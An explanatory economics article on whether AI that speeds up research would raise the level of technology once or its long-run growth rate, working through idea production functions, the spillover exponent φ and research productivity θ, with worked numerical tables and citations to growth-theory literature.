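# Does faster research through AI raise the level of technology once, or its growth rate for good?

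## What is the difference between a higher level of technology and a faster rate of growth?

Technology advances mainly through research, and artificial intelligence now does part of that research. To work out the effects, we can use growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why incomes rise over decades. It treats technology as a quantity, A, which is the stock of useful ideas. Economists measure A by how productive it makes people. For AI software, the measure is how much capability a given amount of computing yields. If AI speeds up research, A will grow faster at least at first, but it is much harder to say whether the faster growth will last.

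On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, steady growth is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Two hypothetical curves start with technology growing at 2 percent a year, and on both, growth then jumps to 4 percent for ten years. On the first, growth then drops back to 2 percent, and the line runs parallel to the old trend, permanently about 21 percent above it. On the second, growth stays at 4 percent, so technology is 2.6 times as high as on the old trend fifty years after the jump, and seven times as high after a hundred years.

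Economists call the parallel line a level effect and the steeper line a growth effect. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Charles Jones (2002) describes how a level effect works in standard models. Growth rises for a time and then returns to its original rate, while income stays higher for good. During this period, called the transition, growth in most models fades gradually instead of dropping in a single year. For the first ten years, though, the two curves are identical. A forecaster who saw only those years couldn't tell which curve they were on, so they also need some account of where new ideas come from.

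### The equation for new ideas

That account is usually a single equation, the idea production function. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of what AI might do to output and wages, give its standard form. With R for research input, it reads:

new ideas per year = θ × A^φ × R^λ

Research input, R, is the quality-adjusted amount of research that people or AI systems do. Research productivity, θ, is a multiplier, so doubling it doubles the number of new ideas that the same research input produces from the same stock of ideas.

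The spillover exponent, φ, describes how the existing stock of ideas affects the search for new ones. If the stock doubles while θ and R stay constant, the number of new ideas per year is multiplied by 2^φ. The growth rate is multiplied by half that factor, 2^(φ−1), because it equals new ideas divided by the stock, which has doubled.

| φ | New ideas per year after A doubles | Growth rate of A after A doubles |
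|---|---|---|
| 1 | twice as many | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 0.71 of the old rate |
| 0 | unchanged | half the old rate |
| −1 | half as many | a quarter of the old rate |

A positive φ means that old discoveries help with new ones, as calculus helped physics. A negative φ means that researchers have already picked the easy finds. The row for 0.5 is the one that people tend to misread. Past ideas are a real help there, and researchers turn out more ideas every year, yet the growth rate still falls, because the help does not keep pace with the stock. (Some papers write β for 1 − φ and speak of ideas "getting harder to find" whenever β is above zero. The equation is the same.)

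The crowding exponent, λ, describes how the number of researchers working at the same time affects the output of new ideas, whereas φ describes the effect of earlier research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 1.41 times as many, since some of the added researchers find what a colleague was about to find anyway.

The long-run growth rate follows in two steps. Dividing the equation by A turns new ideas into a growth rate:

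growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ − 1) × R^λ

When φ is below 1, the exponent on A is negative, so a rising stock of ideas drags growth down while rising research input pushes it up. Growth is steady only if the two cancel. Let A grow at the rate g and research input at the rate n. The drag is then (1 − φ)g a year and the push is λn. Setting them equal gives the steady-state growth rate:

g = λn / (1 − φ)

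With λ at 0.5, φ at 0 and research input growing by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 2 percent a year. If research input stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year. The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is called returns to research, or r. A 1 percent rise in research input raises technology by r percent in the long run, so steady-state growth is r times n, the growth rate of research input.

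The economy also moves back towards its steady state. Trammell and Korinek point out that growth slows when technology is ahead of its steady-state path and picks up when it is behind.

Research productivity, θ, does not appear in the formula because it affects the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Doubling θ initially doubles the flow of new ideas. The stock of ideas then grows faster than research input can sustain, and with φ below 1, each addition to the stock makes the next 1 percent harder to get. Growth slows until the drag from the larger stock has offset the whole gain from the higher θ. The economy ends up with a larger stock of ideas than it would otherwise have had, growing at the original rate.

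The same result holds in a more detailed model. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) adds physical capital, research spending that rises with output, and knowledge that goes out of date. Research efficiency still changes only the level of technology and the transition, while long-run growth depends on population growth and the model's exponents. However, if existing knowledge obstructs new discovery strongly enough, the economy may never settle. Knowledge overshoots its path, new ideas become too scarce to replace what goes out of date, and the stock shrinks. Discovery then gets easier, and the cycle starts again. Le Van and colleagues present the parameter values behind these cycles as a stress test of the theory, not as estimates, so convergence to a steady state remains the sensible default.

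### Romer's assumption and Jones's evidence

Everything so far depends on φ being below 1. The model that made research central to growth theory assumed otherwise. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, part of the work for which Paul Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, set both φ and λ to 1. The stock of ideas then cancels out of the growth equation, and what remains is

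growth rate of A = θ × R

A constant research effort now sustains constant growth forever, and doubling θ permanently doubles the growth rate. Economists call such models fully endogenous.

Romer motivated his model by comparing an engineer working today with one who had the same schooling a hundred years earlier. Today's engineer gets more done because a century of design problems has already been solved. This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that φ is positive. Setting φ to exactly 1 requires that the engineer's output of new designs rise in strict proportion to the stock of existing ones. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose it partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out. He added that whether they were was an empirical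 question that this kind of theory could not resolve.

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, reports that the number of scientists and engineers in research and development in the United States rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. Romer's equation implies that productivity growth should have risen about fivefold, but it showed no clear trend. In Japan, the research workforce more than tripled between 1965 and 1987 while productivity growth declined.

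Growth has been just as steady over a longer period. Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who draws a straight line through US income per person since 1880, on a log scale, and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high, so growth after 1929 was, if anything, slightly slower than before.

Yearly growth rates are noisy, so the data can rule out a fivefold rise in US growth but not a moderate one. Jones's 95 percent interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points. A single country is also a poor test because ideas cross borders, but pooling France, Germany, Japan and the United States doesn't change the result, since research effort was rising in all four.

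*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) kept research as the engine of growth but made a small change to Romer's model to fit the data, letting φ fall below 1. The modified model can explain why growth stayed the same while the number of researchers rose fivefold, because the additional researchers were needed to keep growth from slowing. The earlier theory had excited policymakers because it implied that research subsidies could permanently raise the growth rate. In the modified model, subsidies had, in Jones's words, "level effects but not growth effects". Models of this kind are called semi-endogenous. Research drives growth in them, but lasting growth needs a growing research input.

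*Growth* (Jones 1998), a short comparison of the rival models, describes a group of theories that explain the same facts differently. In these theories, a larger population also brings more kinds of product, so five times the researchers are spread over five times as many product lines, and the number on each line stays the same. The growth rate therefore stays constant even though φ equals 1 within every line, and anything that puts more research into each line raises it permanently. But this explanation needs two coincidences: φ must be 1 within each line, and the number of lines must grow exactly in proportion to population. If lines multiply more slowly than people, growth accelerates as in Romer's model. If they multiply faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth.

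If the rescue is right, research on a single product should not get harder. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's contributions, reports that it does get harder in semiconductors, farming and medicine, and in data on individual firms. According to the review, the growth from each unit of research effort typically halves about every 12 years. A φ below 1 is therefore a much better supported assumption for the economy as a whole.

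### Where US growth has come from since the 1950s

In the steady-state formula, lasting growth depends on n, the growth rate of research input. As long as people do the research, n cannot exceed population growth forever, because there are limits to the share of people who can work as researchers and the number of years anyone can spend in school. Population growth nevertheless explains very little of the growth in American incomes.

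In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) split the growth in US income per person since the 1950s, roughly 2 percent a year, into its sources. Capital contributed nothing in this accounting because it grew only as fast as output.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Longer schooling | 0.5 | Average education rose by almost a year per decade |
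| More people in work | 0.2 | The employed share of the population rose from about 55 to 62 percent |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 | Discrimination against women and Black Americans declined |
| More of the workforce in research | 0.7 | The research share grew by about 2 percent a year |
| Population growth | 0.3 | The labour force grew by about 1 percent a year |

Only the source of growth in the last row can continue indefinitely. The other four, which make up 1.7 of the 2 points, are level effects, meaning that each raised the path of income but cannot keep adding to growth. American schooling, for example, has already levelled off for people born in recent decades.

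Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and two of the numbers are uncertain. He tentatively took the 0.3 for better use of talent from one study of the declining barriers. The split between the last two rows depends on returns to research, r, which he set at one third. Growth in ideas was 1 percent a year after he subtracted everything else, so research input must have grown by 3 percent a year, with 1 percent from a larger labour force and 2 percent from a larger share of it doing research. A different r would change the split, but only a very different r would overturn the result. In the 2002 study, which covers 1950 to 1993, Jones tried values from 0.05 to 0.33, and the part of growth that could last was between 3 and 20 percent of the total.

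A single level effect produces a burst of growth followed by a decline, which the American record does not show. Jones argued in 2002 that most growth could still be transition because the level effects kept coming. Schooling and the share of workers in research rose year after year, so each new push arrived while the earlier ones were wearing off. Growth therefore held constant for decades at a rate well above what the economy could sustain. When the pushes end, growth should fall gradually towards its steady state, which is about 0.3 percent a year with r at one third and a labour force growing by 1 percent a year.

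Level effects can be large, and they account for most of the rise in American living standards within living memory. A long straight line on a log chart is therefore weak evidence of a growth effect, because a series of level effects can produce the same line for two generations.

### What a speed-up from AI could do

If AI speeds up research, it could have a level effect, which puts technology on a higher path with the same steady-state growth rate, or a growth effect, which raises the steady-state rate itself. Trammell and Korinek compare a growth effect to the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to more than 2 percent a year.

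The remaining possibility is explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Better technology has little or no effect on the number of people, but it might increase the number of AI researchers, who could then improve technology further. This loop would continue only if returns to research were high enough. Trammell and Korinek distinguish growth that accelerates without limit over endless time from growth that makes output infinite at a finite date. Physics rules out infinite output, as well as any steady percentage growth that never ends. They take seriously a path that resembles one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or some other limit that has not mattered much so far begins to constrain growth.

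Which of the three applies depends on where AI enters the equation. AI could raise θ, so that the same amount of research yields more ideas. It could change φ by helping researchers draw on others' findings. It could add to R, either once or every year. It could also take over some research tasks and leave the rest to people.

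## If AI makes research faster once, how long does growth stay higher?

AI could multiply research productivity, θ, by a fixed factor k and change nothing else in the idea production function. Researchers would keep that advantage for good, but the AI would never improve again.

Trammell and Korinek equate such a boost with a one-time increase in the supply of effective researchers. With λ at 0.5, doubling θ has the same effect as quadrupling the number of researchers. They write that the boost puts the economy on a higher path but "does not increase the growth rate or have any other transformative effects". That describes the long run, and the faster growth may still last for much of a working life before it fades. The idea production function is simple enough to solve exactly for the whole path.

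### How growth returns to its old rate

Suppose technology is growing at its steady-state rate, g* = λn/(1 − φ), when the boost happens. The boost does not immediately change the stock of ideas or the research input, so growth jumps from g* to k times g*.

From then on, the push from research input and the drag from the stock of ideas determine how growth changes:

proportional change in g per year = λn − (1 − φ)g

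Just after the boost, the drag is k times as large as before but the push is the same, so growth starts to fall. As g approaches g*, the extra drag shrinks and growth falls more slowly.

To solve for the path, it helps to work with 1/g instead of g, because the equation then becomes linear:

change in 1/g per year = (1 − φ) − λn × (1/g)

This comes to rest when 1/g equals 1/g*, and the remaining distance shrinks at the constant rate λn. Right after the boost, 1/g is 1/(k × g*), so the distance is (1 − 1/k)/g*. After t years, a fraction exp(−λnt) of that distance remains. Turning 1/g back into g gives the growth rate t years after the boost:

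g(t) = g* / (1 − (1 − 1/k) × exp(−λnt))

On a steady path, technology grows at rate g*, and rearranging the growth equation gives A^(1 − φ) = θ × R^λ / g*. If AI multiplies θ by k, A^(1 − φ) also ends up k times as high, so the level of technology, A, ends up k^(1/(1 − φ)) times as high as it would have been.

Suppose a boost doubles research productivity, so k is 2. Let λn be 4 percent a year, which assumes that research input grows by 4 percent and researchers never duplicate each other's work. Let φ be −2.1, an estimate for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). Steady-state growth is then 4/3.1, or 1.29 percent a year. These assumptions are ordinary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis of very rapid AI progress, uses almost the same baseline, with 4 percent growth in researchers and 1.25 percent growth in technology.

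| Years after the boost | Growth of technology, percent a year | Technology compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.58 | the same |
| 10 | 1.94 | 10 percent higher |
| 20 | 1.66 | 15 percent higher |
| 43 | 1.42 | 21 percent higher |
| 100 | 1.30 | 25 percent higher |

Permanently doubling every researcher's productivity eventually makes technology about 25 percent better than it would have been. Most people alive at the time of the boost would die before the full gain arrived. Half of the increase in the growth rate is gone after about 10 years, and nine tenths after about 43.

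A larger boost fades faster at first, because very fast growth adds ideas quickly and the drag builds up with them. If AI multiplied θ by ten, growth would jump to 12.9 percent a year, but half of the increase would disappear in less than two and a half years. Technology would end up 2.1 times as high as on the old path.

### What determines the length of the fade

The spillover exponent, φ, does not appear in the term exp(−λnt), even though it is what makes growth fade, because its two effects cancel. With φ at −2.1, each additional 1 percent of technology lowers the growth rate 3.1 times as much as it would with φ at 0. But steady-state growth is also 3.1 times slower, so technology takes 3.1 times as long to rise by 1 percent, and the drag on the growth rate per year is the same.

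Without AI, growing research input raises the flow of research by 4 percent a year, so the flow doubles in 17 years. An AI boost with k at 2 doubles it in one day. Technology catches up over the following decades and ends up 17 years ahead of its old path. The value of φ determines how much technology advances in those 17 years. It advances 25 percent if φ is −2.1 and 100 percent if φ is 0. With φ at 0, growth would jump from 4 to 8 percent, but half of that increase would still be gone after 10 years.

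The fade therefore takes longer when research input is growing slowly:

| λn, percent a year | Half of the excess gone | Nine tenths gone | Final lead over the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 years | 43 years | 17 years |
| 2 | 20 years | 85 years | 35 years |
| 1 | 41 years | 170 years | 69 years |

For a given φ, a lead of 69 years and a lead of 17 years represent the same gain in the level of technology. The economy in the bottom row grows a quarter as fast, so it takes four times as long to make that gain.

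These figures describe technology, and incomes may take longer to respond because firms also have to build up capital. Groth and Wendner note that the more slowly an economy approaches its steady state, the longer it takes to get the full benefit of any policy that raises growth temporarily. They cite an estimate by Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (1992) that income closes about 2 percent of the gap to its steady state each year, so closing half the gap takes around 35 years.

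### If research input stops growing

With people doing the research, input cannot grow by 4 percent a year forever. If it stopped growing on the day of the boost, there would be no steady positive rate for growth to return to. The push would be zero and only the drag would remain:

g(t) = k × g* / (1 + (1 − φ) × k × g* × t)

In the worked case, growth still jumps to 2.58 percent, but it is back at its old rate of 1.29 percent after twelve and a half years and keeps falling. After 50 years it is 0.52 percent, compared with 0.43 percent without the boost, and technology is about 18 percent higher than it would have been. The gain eventually approaches the same 25 percent. Someone who compared growth only with its old rate would miss the benefit from AI.

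Technology still improves without a ceiling on a path like this, so the path is not stagnation either. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) argue in *When economic growth is less than exponential* for treating it as a regular kind of growth. The growth rate declines at a rate proportional to itself, so it falls more slowly as growth slows. Groth and colleagues also show that when population is constant, Jones's model and two other growth models produce a range of such paths between exponential growth and a standstill.

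### If the boost goes away again

A level effect also depends on the boost staying in place. Suppose researchers lost their AI tools after ten years and θ fell back to its old value. In the worked case, growth would drop from 1.94 to 0.97 percent, below the original 1.29 percent. Technology would still improve, but its level would be too high for the research effort to sustain the original growth rate, so the old path would slowly catch up.

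Le Van and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated a temporary increase in the share of savings that goes to research. Technology growth rose during the increase and dipped by a matching amount afterwards, with no lasting effect. In another experiment, they moved a tenth of the labour force from production into research. Unlike a higher θ, this immediately lowered output, by 6.8 percent.

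### When research productivity keeps rising

*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) also models AI as a multiplier on research productivity. Unless φ is 1, growth in that model lasts only if AI or research input keeps rising.

The effect of a continuing rise is easy to calculate. Let θ grow by q percent a year. The push on the growth rate is then λn + q, and setting it equal to the drag gives

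g = (λn + q) / (1 − φ)

With q at 4 percent in the worked case, steady-state growth doubles from 1.29 to 2.58 percent and stays there. This growth effect occurs with φ still at −2.1, so it does not require ideas to be easy to find. But AI must keep doubling research productivity every 17 years indefinitely, whereas the level effect needed only one doubling.

In the early years, the growth effect is the smaller of the two. Ten years after the start, technology is 2.5 percent above its old path if θ rises by 4 percent a year, compared with almost 10 percent after the one-time doubling. The steady rise overtakes the doubling in year 27. After a century, technology is 2.9 times as high as on the old path with the steady rise and 1.25 times as high with the doubling.

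Whether θ can keep rising depends on where better AI comes from, which a fixed multiplier leaves out. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, gave AI an equation of its own. Their research-augmenting model has a stock of general knowledge, G, which makes workers more productive, and a stock of AI knowledge, M, which makes researchers more productive:

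growth rate of G = (M × R₁)^λ × G^(−β)

growth rate of M = (G × R₂)^λ × M^(−γ)

R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of researchers in the two fields, and β and γ measure how quickly ideas in each get harder to find. In the equation for G, the role of θ is played by AI knowledge, which rises as long as AI research makes progress. General knowledge also helps AI research.

For their main simulations, Almeida and colleagues set β to 3.1, the value for the US economy, and γ to 0.4, a value estimated for semiconductors. They set λ to 0.8 in both fields and let the number of researchers grow by 1 percent a year. In the model's long run, general knowledge grows by 1.6 percent a year and AI knowledge by 5.2 percent. If AI knowledge were frozen, general knowledge would grow by only about 0.26 percent a year, so the feedback between the two fields multiplies its long-run growth rate by about six.

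That is a large growth effect, but it multiplies population growth instead of replacing it. When the number of researchers shrinks by 1 percent a year, the steady-state formulas give growth rates of −1.6 and −5.2 percent. Nothing in the two equations destroys knowledge, however, so growth would fade towards zero rather than turn negative. AI that depends on human researchers for its own improvement cannot sustain growth once their number is falling.

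Almeida and colleagues also simulated the transition, using official projections of US population growth for this century. Growth in both fields rose sharply, far more so in AI, and then fell rapidly. This overshoot lasted around 10 years. With other published estimates for the exponents, it was smaller but lasted longer. They conclude that AI alone may not be enough to accelerate the production of ideas indefinitely, and that explosive growth would be possible only in the very short run.

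The burst lasted about ten years, but the whole transition takes longer. At the end of the simulated period, general knowledge was still growing by 2.6 percent a year and AI knowledge by 9 percent, although the steady-state rates for the same population had fallen below zero. This is consistent with the formula for a single boost, in which excess growth fades very slowly when research input barely grows.

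The conclusion about explosive growth also depends heavily on γ. Growth in the model settles down only if β × γ is larger than λ squared, and with the main values these are 1.24 and 0.64. If γ were below about 0.21 instead of 0.4, growth would keep accelerating. Just below that threshold, AI ideas would still be getting harder to find, but only about half as quickly as the semiconductor figure implies. Almeida and colleagues call the combinations that lead to an explosion perhaps unlikely, but their value for γ comes from semiconductors and is weak evidence about algorithms.

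A single boost to research could also lead to a more lasting rise in growth. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek consider AI that takes over research while production still needs people. The resulting acceleration might be temporary on its own, but they add that it could become permanent in practice, because faster research would lead sooner to machines that can do all other work as well.

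### When φ is 1 or close to it

If φ were exactly 1, as in Romer's model, even a single boost would have a growth effect. Jones's evidence is against that value, but if φ is only slightly below 1, growth falls back very slowly after a boost. If research input is constant and a boost raises growth to 2.58 percent a year, growth takes twelve and a half years to halve with φ at −2.1 and almost four centuries with φ at 0.9. Strictly speaking, the boost has only a level effect in both cases, but nobody making plans could tell the second case from a growth effect. Jones also accepts that models with φ at exactly 1 predict reasonably well as long as the true value is close to 1.

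### Growth models in which product variety rises with population

A single boost could also have a growth effect in the rival models that Jones described, where the number of products rises with population and research per product stays constant. *Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1998) began this later generation of fully endogenous models. Young argues that more profitable innovation can lead to a greater variety of solutions to similar problems instead of better ones.

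Growth in such a model has a part that comes from added variety, which depends on population growth, and a part that comes from improving each product:

growth = variety part + θ × researchers per product

A one-time rise in θ permanently raises growth from product improvement in the same proportion. If growth were 2 percent, with 0.5 points from variety and 1.5 from product improvement, doubling θ would raise it to 3.5 percent for good.

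It is doubtful that AI would have this effect even if the models are right. If AI makes innovation more profitable, Young's mechanism could absorb part of the boost, because firms would launch more products and spread the additional research over them. Trammell and Korinek point out that in many of these models, faster innovation also leaves innovators less time to earn back their costs before a better product replaces theirs, which makes investing in research less attractive. In one model they discuss, partly automating research even lowers the growth rate.

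The models also have to account for evidence that research on individual products gets harder. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, explains how their defenders could do this. Firms might abandon a product once it becomes too hard to improve and replace it with one that still has room for improvement. Anyone tracking a single product would then see diminishing returns, even though research on the average product in use is as productive as ever. Trammell still thinks that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the fall in progress per unit of research, and worries that people forecasting AI's effects have relied too much on semi-endogenous models.

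Trammell's own, more basic objection is that if growth in each product depends on the number of researchers working on it, a country could halve its range of products, put twice as many researchers on each of the rest, and double the rate at which they improve. Halving the range again would double the rate again. In almost all of these models, the faster improvement more than makes up for the lost variety, so economies could have had explosive growth all along by making fewer kinds of things. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently cutting product variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as making the economy about 100 times more productive. It is hard to believe that every government and company has overlooked such a gain.

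Young's model avoids this conclusion by assuming that additional research on a given product has severely diminishing returns. Some version of that is plausible, since no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. But the assumption weakens the case for a growth effect from AI. If the limit comes from how quickly people can run one experiment after another, AI would hardly raise growth by adding research effort and would have to make the experiments themselves faster. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* calls the assumption empirically questionable and concludes that growing product variety is not the main reason why larger populations have not brought faster growth.

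## What happens if AI helps researchers build on more of what is already known?

A higher θ makes every search more productive by the same factor, however much people already know. AI could also help researchers use existing knowledge. It might find a relevant result in a neighbouring field, summarise a literature that nobody has time to read, or show that two known methods can be combined. This kind of help raises the spillover exponent, φ, in the idea production function.

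A one-time rise in θ increases growth only temporarily, but a one-time rise in φ permanently increases steady-state growth, because φ appears in its formula, g = λn/(1 − φ). With λn at 4 percent a year, moving φ from −2.1 to −1.1 raises steady-state growth from 4/3.1, or 1.29 percent, to 4/2.1, or 1.90 percent. Ideas still get harder to find, but more slowly, so the same growth in research input supports faster growth in technology.

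The same increase in φ raises steady-state growth more when φ is already high. Raising φ by another point, from −1.1 to −0.1, would lift steady-state growth to 3.64 percent.

If research input stays constant, though, a higher φ only slows the decline in growth. Growth of 1.29 percent a year would halve in 25 years if φ is −2.1 and in 37 years if φ is −1.1.

### What happens on the day φ rises

The immediate effect of a change in φ depends on the units used to measure A. If A is an index that equals 1 at the time of the change, growth does not change at first, because 1 to any power is 1. If the index is 100, raising φ by 1 multiplies the flow of new ideas by 100, and growth jumps from 1.29 to 129 percent a year. If the index is 0.01, growth falls sharply instead. The technology and the steady-state growth rate of 1.90 percent are the same in all three cases, but the paths to that rate differ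 greatly.

A modeller must therefore specify separately how growth changes on the first day, and adjust θ to match. The simplest assumption is that growth doesn't jump and AI helps only as the stock of ideas expands from its present size. The table compares a one-point rise in φ under that assumption with a doubling of θ.

| Years after the change | Growth after φ rises, percent a year | Technology after φ rises, compared with the old path | Technology after θ doubles, compared with the old path |
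|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | the same | the same |
| 10 | 1.44 | 1 percent higher | 10 percent higher |
| 20 | 1.57 | 3 percent higher | 15 percent higher |
| 50 | 1.79 | 16 percent higher | 22 percent higher |
| 100 | 1.89 | 54 percent higher | 25 percent higher |

The rise in φ has the lasting effect on growth, but it takes about 61 years to overtake the doubling of θ.

### New ideas as combinations of old ones

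*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) offers a way to see how AI might change φ. It models each new idea as a combination of existing ones. Nobody can know all A existing ideas, so in the model a researcher has access to only A^φ of them, with φ between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5 and a million ideas exist, a researcher can draw on a thousand of them, or 0.1 percent. When the stock doubles, the researcher can draw on 1,414 ideas, but that is only 0.07 percent of the total. Economists call this growing difficulty of keeping up with existing ideas the burden of knowledge.

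Any idea within reach can be either in a combination or out of it, so the number of possible combinations, Z, is 2^(A^φ). Ten ideas allow 1,024 combinations and twenty allow more than a million. Most are worthless, and researchers have already found many of the good ones. The model turns combinations into discoveries with this rule:

new ideas per researcher = θ × (Z^α − 1) / α

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, describes how well researchers can pick out good combinations as the number of combinations grows. If α is 1, discoveries rise in proportion to that number. As α approaches 0, the right-hand side approaches θ × ln Z, which is about 0.69 × θ × A^φ. Multiplying this by research input to the power λ gives the ordinary idea production function, with a slightly different constant.

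Agrawal and colleagues link α = 0 to purely local search, in which a researcher starts with a combination that works and changes one element at a time. The number of variations to try then grows only in proportion to the number of ideas the researcher knows, and the vast majority of combinations remain out of reach.

### Where AI enters the combination model

AI can enter this model through θ, φ or α. If it lets researchers do the same search faster, it raises θ, which raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

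If AI gives researchers access to more of the stock of knowledge, it raises φ and so raises the growth rate for good. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of BenchSci, a search tool that extracts reports on antibodies and other compounds from millions of papers to help scientists choose the right compounds for their experiments. They cite an estimate that the number of scientific papers grows by 8 to 9 percent a year, which makes such tools more useful over time.

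AI could also raise α by getting better at predicting which combinations will work. Examples from the same work are Atomwise, which predicts which molecules might make good drugs, and Deep Genomics, which predicts what a change in DNA will do inside a cell. Trammell and Korinek show that if α rises above zero and stays there, output in the model grows explosively, reaching infinity at a finite date.

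This happens because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ideas researchers can access, so even a tiny α eventually outweighs the growing difficulty of research. The table shows the growth rate that one unit of research produces when θ is 1 and φ is 0.5.

| Existing ideas | Ideas within one researcher's reach | Growth with α at 0 | Growth with α at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
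| 100 | 10 | 6.9 percent | 7.2 percent |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.69 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.07 percent | 10.2 percent |

With α at 0.01, growth per unit of research falls until there are about 53,000 ideas, then rises. Before that point, the figures look much like those of an economy with α at zero, so decades of increasingly difficult research cannot rule out a small positive α. Trammell and Korinek infer that if the model is roughly right, α must be zero today, since growth is not exploding. But growth would also not be exploding in an economy with a small positive α that had not yet reached its turning point.

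Agrawal and colleagues do not predict explosive growth, because they assume that as the stock of ideas grows, the search eventually becomes too complex for any discovery technology and α falls back to zero. Under that assumption, AI that raises α speeds up growth for a time but leaves the steady-state rate unchanged. They chose the assumption partly for convenience, since growth that rises without limit would break any reasonable growth model. Neither they nor Trammell and Korinek measure α. The same AI system could therefore have a level effect or cause explosive growth, depending on whether its predictions keep up with the size of the search.

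α also determines how much researchers gain by working in larger teams. In an extended version of the model, team members pool the ideas they know. A merged team makes exactly as many discoveries as the two teams made separately if α is zero, and more if α is positive, because it can combine ideas from both. In that case, AI that makes collaboration easier would add to the benefit of AI that predicts good combinations.

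### How far better access could raise growth

The combination model requires φ to be positive, because researchers never lose access to ideas as the stock grows. Trammell and Korinek point out that this conflicts with the estimate of −2.1 for the US economy. A negative φ would mean that each researcher could use fewer ideas every year, even in absolute terms, which is hard to believe.

One way to reconcile the two is to separate access from the depletion of easy discoveries. Suppose each researcher can reach A^0.5 of the A existing ideas, while depletion multiplies research output by A^(−2.6). The exponents add up to −2.1, as in the data, but AI that improves access can change only the 0.5. Raising it to 0.6 brings the total to −2.0 and lifts steady-state growth from 1.29 to 1.33 percent. If every researcher could reach every idea, the access exponent would be 1, the total would be −1.6,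 and steady-state growth would be 1.54 percent. The starting value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but better access can never raise the exponent by more than 1, and a gain that large would require taking each researcher from one usable idea to all of them.

Better access would also have an immediate effect here, because A is now a count of ideas rather than an index with arbitrary units. With a million existing ideas, raising the access exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 increases each researcher's reach from 1,000 to almost 4,000 ideas. Growth would jump from 1.29 to 5.1 percent, fall to 2.0 percent after 20 years and eventually settle at 1.33 percent. Nearly all of the initial increase in growth would be temporary, even though φ had risen permanently.

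Trammell and Korinek suggest that online libraries and good search engines have arguably already raised φ, so past growth may offer a test. Agrawal and colleagues quote Robert Gordon's estimates that US productivity grew 0.57 percent a year from 1970 to 1994, 1.03 percent from 1994 to 2004, and 0.40 percent from 2004 to 2014. Ten years of faster growth followed by slower growth than before looks more like a temporary boost than a lasting rise in the growth rate. This evidence is weak, however, because computers also raised productivity outside research, and a modest rise in φ could take decades to show up.

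### If φ rises as AI improves

So far φ has risen once, on a given day. The third model of Almeida and colleagues, which treats AI as a facilitator of innovation, lets it rise gradually as AI knowledge accumulates. As in their research-augmenting model, G is general knowledge, M is AI knowledge, and R₁ and R₂ are the researchers in each field. Leaving out constant multipliers, the equations are:

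growth rate of G = R₁^λ × G^(φ − 1), where φ = ln(c + M/G)

growth rate of M = R₂^λ × M^(−γ)

The reasoning behind the first equation is that AI helps to combine, summarise and organise what people already know, so general knowledge becomes more useful when there is more AI relative to it. The constant c is arbitrary. If c + M/G is below 1, φ is negative and old ideas make new ones harder to find. If c + M/G is between 1 and about 2.72, φ is between 0 and 1. If it is higher, φ exceeds 1 and the economy no longer needs a growing number of researchers.

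Almeida and colleagues describe these as stages that an economy could pass through as AI accumulates, and say that the final stage cannot be known in advance. But their equations narrow it down. The second equation does not depend on G, so AI knowledge settles into growth of λn/γ a year. If general knowledge grew faster than that, M/G would fall, which would lower φ and slow the growth of general knowledge. If it grew more slowly, φ would rise. General knowledge therefore ends up growing at the same rate as AI knowledge, which requires φ to settle at 1 − γ.

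In their simulations, λ is 0.1, γ is 0.14 and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year. φ would then be 0.86 in the long run, and both kinds of knowledge would grow by about 0.7 percent a year. φ stays below 1 as long as AI ideas get even slightly harder to find.

The model is more useful for finding where φ stops rising than for finding how much AI has raised it so far, because φ's starting value is much less certain. In the data Almeida and colleagues use, general knowledge is about 40 times as large as AI knowledge. With c at zero, φ would start at −3.7, but measuring AI knowledge in other units would give a different number.

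AI raises the long-run growth rate in this model, because φ ends up higher than it would be with a fixed ratio of AI to general knowledge. But that rate is limited by the growth of AI knowledge, which still depends on a growing number of human researchers. Almeida and colleagues conclude that AI does not cause explosive growth in this model. In their simulation of the transition, growth in both fields again overshoots its long-run rate and then declines.

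### How to tell a rise in φ from a rise in θ

The benefit of a higher φ grows with the stock of ideas, A, unlike the benefit of a higher θ. If φ rises by 1, the benefit doubles every time A doubles.

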